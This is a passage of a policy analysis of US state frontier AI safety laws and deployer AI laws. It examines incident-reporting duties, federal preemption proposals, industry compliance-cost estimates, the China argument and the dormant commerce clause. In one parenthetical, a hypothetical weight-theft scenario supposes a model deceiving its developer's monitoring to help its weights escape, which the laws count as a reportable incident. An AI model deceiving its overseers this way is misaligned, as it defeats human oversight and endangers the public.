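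On **whistleblowers**, California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and require large developers to give them a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. California goes further than Illinois once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, so employees in New York have only the state's general whistleblower law.

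Law firms advising the same kind of client have described the three states' frontier AI laws in opposite terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". That is a fair description of state AI laws generally, which the phrase covers, but the texts of the frontier laws better fit the description of a national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois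 audit as the prominent exception.

The three state laws may become less similar. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers would have to supply after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027, and if the legislature adopted one, the California threshold could move away from the other two. Cities are less likely to add to the differences, because Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state and California overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

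### When a state accepts federal compliance

All three laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by following a federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that opts in must follow the federal standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. New York has nearly the same arrangement but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they send them to federal officials.

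Illinois's exemption is broader but has stricter conditions. The state's agency must designate any federal law that qualifies, and a developer can then satisfy the whole act by complying with that law. To qualify, the federal law must have incident reporting and an approach to catastrophic risk that are equivalent to Illinois's, and independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, called the scope of the duties in the June 2026 draft "remarkably similar" to that of the three state laws. If Congress enacted those duties without the preemption clause, the draft's audits, due every six months, would probably satisfy Illinois. But the draft allows 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow three, so those two states could reasonably refuse to treat its deadline as equivalent. If Illinois refused, developers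 would lose the exemption from its entire act.

A 72-hour federal deadline would remove that obstacle. If the federal definition of an incident were also close enough to the states' definitions, Congress could give developers a nearly uniform reporting standard without preempting state law. California and New York would keep their own rules on frameworks and transparency reports.

### One theft of model weights

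Suppose intruders copy the weights of a large developer's frontier model in March 2027. The developer operates in all three states. It discovers the theft the same day, and nobody has been hurt.

It does not have to report the theft under any of the three laws. Each one counts unauthorized access to model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Even if the thieves used the model to steal $200 million from banks, no report would be due, because harm to property counts only at the catastrophic level of more than $1 billion. (If the model had deceived the company's own monitoring to help the weights escape, the answer could be different. All three laws treat such deception as an incident, even without an injury, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.)

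The federal draft would be stricter here than any of the state laws because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, its definition does not require actual harm. A developer would have to report a theft to a federal office even if it had caused no harm. Two of the states set a shorter deadline than the draft, however, and a federal floor would have to resolve that mismatch.

Now suppose the thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday, June 7, 2027, the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that the stolen model was responsible. It could argue that the later attack caused the death and the theft did not, since none of the statutes defines "results in". A cautious company would file anyway:

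| Law | Who receives the report | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | When the developer discovers the incident | Tuesday, June 22 |
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Thursday, June 10, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | When the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Thursday, June 10, 9 a.m. |

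If the attack is still going on and more patients are in danger, the company also has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. All three laws use the same wording for this duty, so one call to the FBI on Monday might well satisfy all of them.

A developer could use one report, written to the strictest standard, in all three states. The report needs the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and a statement of whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer that finishes the report by Thursday morning has met every deadline, including California's. It then has to send the report to four offices, because no state accepts a report made to another state in place of its own. New York could later ask for more by regulation.

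A large developer that failed to report would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

The laws in the example differ in their deadlines and addresses but do not conflict, since complying with Illinois's law would not put the developer in breach of New York's or California's. Each statute also lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to comply with any federal or state law, which guards against one likely source of conflict.

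### Laws that reach deployers

State laws differ more when they cover businesses that use AI. These laws have no computing threshold and apply based on what a system is used for, so they can cover an employer or a college.

**Colorado** has changed its approach the most. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful bias in an AI system's decisions). The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, xAI challenged it in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

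According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers and was expected to start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delayed it. It drops the old law's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Companies still have to make disclosures and keep records, and face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

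People turned down with the help of such a tool have the right to receive a disclosure explaining the decision, correct wrong personal data and request meaningful human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company first gets 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation.

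**Connecticut's SB 5**, which Governor Lamont signed in late May 2026, is much broader. Operators of companion chatbots must have protocols for detecting and responding to users who express thoughts of self-harm (Hunton, 2026). Since October 1, 2026, employers that give notice of a mass layoff have had to tell the state whether AI or another technological change was a cause (Scace, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the remaining provisions take effect in stages until January 2028.

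Connecticut's rules on hiring tools apply to systems deployed from October 1, 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that these rules require disclosure but not risk assessments, and do not address "algorithmic discrimination", the central concept in Colorado's original law.

**Texas** took a third approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A system's unequal effect on different groups does not by itself prove intent. The act imposes no general duty on private employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants.

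An employer that used one screening tool in the three states in late 2027 could obey all three laws by giving every applicant the notice Connecticut requires, giving every rejected applicant the rights Colorado grants, and avoiding intentional discrimination, which federal law already forbids. But it would have no single strictest law to follow, whereas a frontier developer nearly has one in Illinois's. Colorado's law is stricter after a rejection, while Connecticut's requires information about layoffs. The tests for coverage also differ. Colorado's law covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision, and Connecticut's covers one that is a "substantial factor", in the words of the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. Lawyers could dispute whether those tests cover the same tools.

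The CHRO Association calls the workplace laws "an increasingly inconsistent state-level patchwork", which is accurate in the sense that the laws differ. But its members are mostly deployers, and both the June 2026 draft and section 9 of the FRONTIER Act leave state rules on deployers in place. The businesses with the best evidence of a patchwork would therefore have got little relief from either bill.

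## The argument from compliance cost

Employers that face different hiring-tool rules in Colorado and Connecticut have a real complaint, and the industry's main economic argument for a national law generalizes from complaints like it. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Laws that differ from state to state raise the cost of compliance.
2. The added cost is large.
3. It falls hardest on small firms.
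4. A single federal rule would remove it.
5. The saving is worth more than the protection people would lose.

Advocates usually argue for the first three and assume the last two.

Compliance costs support a federal law only to the extent that they come from differences between state laws. A $50,000 bias test, for example, costs the same whether Colorado or Congress requires it, so its cost is no reason to prefer federal law. Most published estimates measure other costs, usually those of strict rules.

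### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a company spends $200,000 complying with its first state's AI law. Each further state adds $5,000 for legal review and filings, plus the cost of any duties that the first state's law did not already impose. If *n* is the number of states and *s* is the share of duties that overlap with the first state's, the total cost is:

$200,000 + (*n* − 1) × [$5,000 + (1 − *s*) × $200,000]

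All of these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the overlap.

| States | Total at 90% overlap | Total at 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $250,000 | $490,000 |
| 10 | $425,000 | $1,505,000 |
| 50 | $1,425,000 | $7,305,000 |

In ten states, the company pays $425,000 if the state laws overlap heavily and $1.5 million if they overlap little. A federal rule with the first state's duties would cost it $200,000, so the differences between state laws add $225,000 with high overlap and $1.3 million with low overlap.

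The formula counts the cost of new duties separately for each state, which can overstate the total. If the nine later states all imposed the same new duties, the company would pay for them once, and the low-overlap total for ten states would fall from about $1.5 million to $385,000. The cost therefore depends more on the number of distinct duties than on the number of states or bills.

The three frontier laws are probably near the high-overlap case, apart from the Illinois audit. Rules on hiring tools overlap less. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that New York City requires employers to measure selection rates across demographic groups, while Colorado's 2024 act asked for impact assessments without naming a metric. An audit written for one might not have satisfied the other. (Colorado dropped its assessments the month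 after the paper appeared.)

*SCITUS* (2026), a study of 15 Canadian organizations, measured a 60 to 70 percent overlap in content among the documents they prepared for different jurisdictions. At 65 percent overlap, the model gives $875,000 for ten states. But the study also reported that the work took three to four weeks per jurisdiction, and that the overlap saved no time because the documents differed in structure and terminology. That helps the industry's case, since shared duties save money only if a firm can reuse its paperwork. However, ten of the 15 organizations were public bodies, and the paper uses these figures as the baseline for promoting its own unified framework.

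### Following the strictest state

A common reply is that a company can obey the strictest state's law everywhere and ignore the rest. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, partly agree, saying that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws." If so, these businesses mostly comply with one law rather than fifty, and their costs come from how strict that law is. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, California's official assessment of its 2018 privacy act, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) similarly expected firms to find it easier to apply California's requirements to all their products than to offer different versions.

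The reply that a company can follow the strictest state law everywhere works if that law includes the other laws' requirements, as Illinois's nearly does for frontier developers. It works less well for employers, because no single state law is the strictest for them.

It also assumes that the strictest law is clear and won't change. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its 2024 act weeks before it was due to take effect. An employer that had prepared early would have paid for impact assessments that the state no longer requires. The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) argues that "vague, sweeping language" left companies unsure whether the act covered them, and that some reconsidered plans to invest in the state. The evidence on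 investment isn't neutral, since it comes from the Colorado Chamber's foundation, but the complaint about vagueness is plausible.

A company subject to more states' laws has more changes to track. If each state had a 10 percent chance of rewriting its AI law in a given year (again an invented figure), a company under one state's law would face a rewrite about once a decade, while a company under ten would have a 65 percent chance of at least one rewrite in any given year.

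Companies would still face uncertainty under a federal law. The June 2026 draft would have expired after three years, and Arnold & Porter lists a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement among the complications for companies in Colorado. Still, companies could follow one changing set of rules more easily than ten. This is probably the best version of the cost argument, though nobody seems to have quantified it.

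### CCIA's $600 billion

The figure industry does offer is much more ambitious. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with about $561 billion coming from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper federal contracting.

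Wagener calculated the tax revenue in three steps:

- A forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has AI raising GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener added that gain to the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, in roughly equal yearly steps.
- The extra GDP comes to $47 billion in 2026 and $659 billion in 2035, or about $3.2 trillion over the ten years.
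- Federal revenue has averaged 17.3 percent of GDP, and 17.3 percent of $3.2 trillion is about $561 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.5 percent figure does not measure the effect of preemption. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) compared an economy that adopts generative AI with one that has none, and did not model state laws. CCIA's table attributes the whole gain to "Federal Preemption of State AI Regs." That attribution is valid only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress preempted the states. Wagener claims less in the text, writing that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption.

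The revenue figure depends almost entirely on an assumption about what share of AI's economic gain state laws would prevent. If they prevented a tenth of it, the figure would be $56 billion, and if they prevented a hundredth, it would be under $6 billion. CCIA describes ways in which differing laws could slow adoption, such as delayed releases and higher insurance premiums, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

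Two comparisons suggest that the share is well below 100 percent. First, Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, and CCIA's figure for preemption alone is 50 percent higher. Second, CBO's February 2026 projections already included faster productivity growth as more people adopt generative AI. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, puts that boost at 0.1 percentage point. If that is an annual rate, it adds up to about 1 percent over a decade, or two-thirds of the gain CCIA credits to preemption. CBO assumes in its baseline that federal law will not change, so it expects this growth without preemption. Repeating CCIA's method on the newer baseline would also count much of the gain twice.

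CCIA's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of forecast. CCIA calls the estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four it lists. Goldman Sachs's forecast, also on the list, is nearly seven times as large, so the same method would give about $3.8 trillion without any change in state law. The way the gains are added up matters a great deal too. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had put the savings at up to $269 billion, of which $204 billion was tax revenue. That version used an older Goldman Sachs projection of faster growth, 0.4 percentage points a year against roughly 0.15 in Penn Wharton's, but counted the gain as a flat $120 billion every year. In November, Wagener let each year's gain build on the last, and the total more than doubled despite the lower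 growth forecast.

Wagener's estimate of $39 billion in contracting savings assumes that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Wagener multiplied the two to get a 3 percent improvement and applied it to $1.3 trillion of professional services contracts. The 20 percent is a guess, and the multiplication treats it as 20 percentage points. If 40 percent of contractors' workers already used AI, a 20 percent rise would add only 8 percentage points, and the saving would be about $16 billion. The government would save either amount only if contractors passed on all of their savings.

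### Estimates for individual AI laws

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent or academic estimate of the cost of differences among state AI laws. The available figures are cost estimates for particular rules.

Crenshaw and Richards modeled the effects of applying Colorado's 2024 act nationwide and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. Because the model assumes the same law in every state, the estimated losses come from the law's content rather than from differences between state laws. The estimate would count equally against a federal statute that copied Colorado's act.

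The input is also weak. Crenshaw and Richards borrowed their method from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank that had modeled a 1 percent rise in production costs across six industries to show what "even a minimal cost burden" would do to Colorado. The 1 percent figure was an illustration, and because the act never took effect, nobody can check it against the act's actual costs.

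The best official figures concern California's privacy rules, which cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2024) estimated that its draft rules would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1.0 billion a year after that. Most of the first-year cost had little to do with AI, since cybersecurity audits made up $2.0 billion of it and automated decision-making $835 million, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*.

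The agency then narrowed the rules, and its ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Changing the content of one state's rules cut the estimated cost by almost $5 billion without any harmonization.

Business groups think the official figures are too low. CalChamber objected in *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) that the agency had understated pay rates and left out businesses in other states that sell to Californians. That omission is serious for this argument because those businesses are the most likely to face several states' laws.

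Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and asked chatbots instead. Two estimated that a risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with the official 120, and a third estimated 90 to 250. These are guesses too, and Rinehart's dollar totals look wrong. Rinehart uses the official numbers to put the cost of the automated-decision rule at $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But those numbers are $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to at most about $3.1 billion.

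The nearest evidence on compliance costs for frontier developers comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Officials expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 each. Rinehart reports that CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber all called this far too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which the state frontier laws treat a developer as large. Audits would cost more than reports, but differences among three similar laws seem unlikely to be a heavy burden on companies of this size.

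A much higher estimate is that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), that figure comes from a 2021 estimate for the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act is one law for the whole bloc, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws.

### Older figures from privacy law

Advocates also borrow from the earlier debate over state privacy laws. In January 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that 50 state privacy laws could impose more than $1 trillion in out-of-state costs over ten years.

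ITIF scored each state by the number of privacy restrictions it had passed and compared the scores with industry profits from 2003 to 2021. Each additional restriction was associated with profits about 0.39 percent lower. ITIF then assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years and that each law would affect businesses in other states in proportion to the enacting state's share of certain consumer industries.

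This is more serious work than CCIA's, since it at least starts from data on state laws. But the score counts restrictions and doesn't account for whether they conflict or overlap. In this model, fifty identical laws would cost as much as fifty contradictory ones with the same number of restrictions. ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2022), says in its headline that the patchwork could cost that much "More Than a Single Federal Law," but the report doesn't model a federal law, so it has no federal cost to subtract from the state total.

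ITIF checked its model against California's official assessment of the state's privacy act. It estimated that the act would cost California's economy $46 billion a year and reported the assessment's figure as "$55 billion annually." But the assessment, by Roland-Holst and colleagues, gave $55 billion as the *initial* cost of compliance, paid once. ITIF's estimate implies $460 billion over ten years, so the two figures differ greatly and the assessment does not confirm the model.

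The $55 billion figure is itself a rough estimate. Roland-Holst and colleagues assumed that 75 percent of California businesses would have to comply, and took their costs from a survey of firms with more than 500 employees. They described the result as an upper bound. It also covers only the cost of one state's law in that state, so it is not evidence of what a patchwork of state laws would cost.

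### Do small firms bear the most?

In principle, compliance should burden smaller businesses more, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue. The model's $425,000 for ten states would be 21 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million a year, and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $2 billion. A January 2026 Fortune commentary, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, similarly argued that large companies can treat state differences as "a manageable cost of doing business", while startups cannot.

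The evidence on compliance costs is weaker for state AI laws. The US Chamber's survey found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about conflicting state and local rules, and a third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers are expectations about laws that mostly had not taken effect. ITIF claims that small businesses would bear at least $200 billion of the $1 trillion in losses it estimates, but it allocated those losses in proportion to each group's share of payroll, so the figure can't show whether small firms would bear more than their share.

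Europe offers better evidence, but it complicates the industry's argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and finds modest overall effects, including a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits. The robust finding is that small firms bear the cost while large ones gain from the resulting market concentration. Because the regulation is a single law for the whole EU, this shows that uniform rules can also burden small firms badly. The review recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

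The heaviest duties and the civil penalties in the state frontier laws apply only to large developers. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under these laws, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. So the argument that compliance costs burden small firms hardly supports preempting frontier safety laws, which are the main target of the FRONTIER Act.

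The argument has more force against laws on deployers, which can apply to quite small businesses. Colorado's original act, though, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from risk assessments, according to S&P Global. California has staggered its deadlines for cybersecurity audits, giving businesses with less than $50 million in revenue until April 2030 (CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). But its rules on automated decisions start in January 2027 for every business they cover, and the agency acknowledges in its official impact statement that the package of regulations affects small businesses.

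Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business and warned that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But most coffee shops would have been exempt from California's privacy act as passed, which covered businesses with more than $25 million in revenue, those handling data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, and those earning at least half their revenue from selling personal data. A small online lender or recruiter with customers in many states is a much better example, since it might well meet one of these tests and has no compliance department.

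Compliance costs for small businesses may fall over time. Roland-Holst and colleagues expected these firms to struggle at first, then buy cheap standardized services, as people buy tax software. A vendor could spread the cost of tracking ten states' laws over thousands of clients, though it would still charge for the work.

### What a federal rule would remove

A federal ceiling would remove the cost of complying with differing state laws only for the laws it displaced. Both of the 2026 House texts would mainly help frontier developers and would hardly help lenders or recruiters. The state laws that cover frontier developers overlap the most, and these developers can best afford to comply with them.

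Under a federal ceiling, companies would also still have to pay to comply with the federal rule. In the model, a company operating in ten states with 90 percent overlap pays $425,000. If Congress replaced the state laws with uniform rules that cost $500,000 to follow, the company would pay more. That could happen to frontier developers under the June 2026 draft, which called for audits every six months, while Illinois calls for one a year. Under a federal floor, states could keep adding duties, and companies would have to pay for those too.

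A moratorium would save the most, because companies would not have to comply with the suspended laws. CCIA has described a moratorium as more like "a temporary coordination mechanism" than deregulation, because it gives Congress time to write national rules. But until Congress wrote them, the saving would come from having fewer rules. A company would avoid the $200,000 cost of complying in its first state as well as the added cost of differences between state laws.

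### Weighing the saving against lost protection

The totals from CCIA, ITIF and the US Chamber leave out the value of the protection that people would lose, so they cannot show that preemption is worth it. California's regulator estimated both the costs and the benefits of its 2025 rules, and put the benefits well above the $4.8 billion cost, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. Roland-Holst and colleagues valued the personal data covered by the state's 2018 privacy act at more than $20 billion a year, but consumers gain only if they use their rights over that data. The free-market International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that the costs were higher than the official figure and that the benefits fell "far short" of them. If analysts can't agree on privacy, where the data at least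 has a market price, they are unlikely to agree on AI safety.

Suppose that state frontier laws impose duties beyond the federal ones, and that these extra duties cost seven large developers $10 million each per year, or $70 million in total (these numbers are invented too). The duties would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 7 percentage points, which seems like a large effect for a safety framework to have. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. Whether the saving from removing the duties is worth it therefore depends mostly on how likely and how bad someone thinks an AI catastrophe would be, and on how much the duties would do to prevent one.

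## The argument that AI is a national matter

Three arguments for a national AI law apply even if compliance costs are small. The first is that a single large state can set the rule for a model the whole country uses. The second is that only the federal government can properly test models for dangerous capabilities. The third is that differing state rules weaken the United States against China. All three give Congress a reason to legislate, but it is less clear that they give it a reason to block state laws.

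### One state's rule for everyone's model

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California requires a safety test before release, people in Ohio also get the tested model, wait just as long for it, and pay part of the cost, though they can't vote for California's legislators. Wage laws don't have this effect, because an employer can pay one minimum wage in California and another in Ohio. President Trump made the same complaint about state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that they sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders."

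The claim is much stronger for rules on building a model than for rules on how people may use it. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. xAI told a federal court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Suspending features in one state can keep its rule from affecting users elsewhere, but a rule on how models are built would affect them too, because no developer is going to train a separate frontier model for Minnesota.

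The best objection is that the benefits of a safety rule cross state lines too. Suppose a rule has national benefits *B* and national costs *C*, and one state's residents get a share *b* of the benefits and bear a share *c* of the costs. The country gains if *B* > *C*. A state that cares only about its own residents will adopt the rule if *bB* > *cC*. If *b* and *c* are equal, the state makes the decision Congress should have made, even though most of the people affected never voted for its legislators.

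In practice, a state's share of a rule's costs can be larger or smaller than its share of the benefits. California has about 12 percent of the country's people but is home to most of the frontier developers, so it probably bears more than 12 percent of the cost through jobs and taxes, which gives it a reason to regulate too little. Illinois has under 4 percent of the population and none of the big developers' headquarters. Suppose a bad rule costs the country $100 million and brings $80 million in benefits. If Illinois gets 4 percent of the benefits and bears 1 percent of the costs, its residents gain $3.2 million at a cost of $1 million, so its legislature has a reason to pass the rule.

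Illinois has the strictest of the three frontier AI laws, which fits the model's prediction that states with few developers overregulate. But one case proves little, and Illinois legislators may simply think audits are worth the money. Under the model, the right federal remedy depends on which way states err. A ceiling would correct overregulation by states with few developers, while a floor would correct underregulation by states with many. If no legislature acts, a company in San Francisco decides for people in Ohio, who elected neither the company nor other states' legislators.

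Many state officials accept that AI development needs a national rule. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). But officials who want a federal law can also want to keep state ones. Keith Ellison, who joined the appeal, was defending Minnesota's nudification ban in court at the time.

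### Testing for weapons and cyberattacks

An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon has to know which of the model's answers are correct, and the correct answers are classified. Parts of biology and cybersecurity pose a similar problem, because intelligence agencies know things about attackers and their methods that they can't publish. No state has anything comparable to the federal government's weapons laboratories, its staff with security clearances, or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models in cooperation with developers.

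Nuclear power is a precedent for treating a dangerous technology as a national matter. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress had reserved the regulation of radiation safety at nuclear plants for the federal government. States could still refuse a new plant on economic grounds.

But the state frontier laws involve little work that requires secret information, since none of them has state officials test models. Federal expertise is therefore a good reason for a federal testing program, which could run alongside the duties that states impose.

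A supporter of preemption could reply that a state can't judge a safety framework without seeing the test results behind it. Incident reports might also contain details that help an attacker, and each state office that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from. These problems are real but fairly small under the present laws, which let developers redact what they publish and don't require state approval to release a model. The security argument would be much stronger against a state that prescribed its own tests for bioweapons risks or decided which models were too dangerous to sell.

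### Competition with China

In the order, Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy." In a letter to the Commerce Department that Rep. Gabe Evans's office published, House members called for a light national framework and warned of ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party."

Competition with China counts against state laws only if those laws slow American developers enough to matter in a contest that also depends on chips, electricity and engineers. There isn't much evidence that they do. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and developers there have kept releasing frontier models. They might have released them sooner without the law, but nobody has shown this. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 it has required many providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments.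 Those rules are national, so they are some evidence that a country can compete with uniform rules, but they don't suggest that it needs lenient ones.

State safety rules might help American companies keep their lead over China. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a successful theft by China would probably reduce that lead more than writing the explanation does.

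One reply is that even a short delay matters when the US lead over China is only months long. That may be right, but a strict federal law would cause the same delay. The China argument mostly supports light regulation, and it supports uniform rules only to the extent that differences between state laws cause further delay.

A less common version of the argument concerns diplomacy. States can't make treaties, so if the United States ever agreed with China to limit dangerous AI development, the federal government would need to bind every American developer to the same terms. This is a better reason for federal authority than the race with China, but it doesn't require Congress to displace state laws in advance, since a treaty or the statute implementing it could override them then.

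### The dormant commerce clause

Some lawyers argue that the Constitution already forbids many state AI laws, which would make an act of Congress unnecessary. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states when Congress has not acted. This doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

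*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) presents the industry's version of the argument. It was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It says that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that Congress's inaction does not authorize states to fill the gap with "sweeping AI laws."

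*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the main obstacle to this argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the law fell almost entirely on farmers who couldn't vote there. The producers said it would raise their costs by about 9 percent. They lost, even though an AI company would be unlikely to have more favorable facts.

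The challengers to California's law conceded that it did not discriminate against other states, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with that effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, pointed out that many state laws influence conduct in other states, and that Congress could displace California's law.

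The justices split over *Pike* balancing. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to weigh them but thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The other four would have let the case continue. A plaintiff who showed a clearly heavier burden might therefore persuade Sotomayor and Kagan, making six votes to let the claim proceed.

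Such a plaintiff seems to have a weak case against the frontier laws. They treat developers from every state alike, and California's falls most heavily on California companies. Reporting duties would probably cost a large developer a tiny fraction of its revenue, far less than the 9 percent rise in costs that wasn't enough for the pork producers to win their case. Courts would also have trouble dismissing the prevention of mass deaths as a minor local benefit.

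Other AI laws would be more open to challenge. A developer can't split a model between states as a farmer can split a herd, so a law that forced it to retrain the model would burden its business everywhere. A state's case would be weakest if it regulated a model that nobody there builds or uses, because *Ross* left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state.

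Another objection to Perault and Ramaswamy's point about inaction is that states don't need authorization from Congress to make law. The dormant commerce clause only limits the power they already have, and Thomas has argued for decades that the Constitution contains no such doctrine. Perault and Ramaswamy's proposal that Congress regulate development and states regulate use is a reasonable design for a statute, and the House drafts of 2026 divide authority similarly. After *Ross*, though, courts seem unlikely to impose that division themselves.

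### Executive Order 14365

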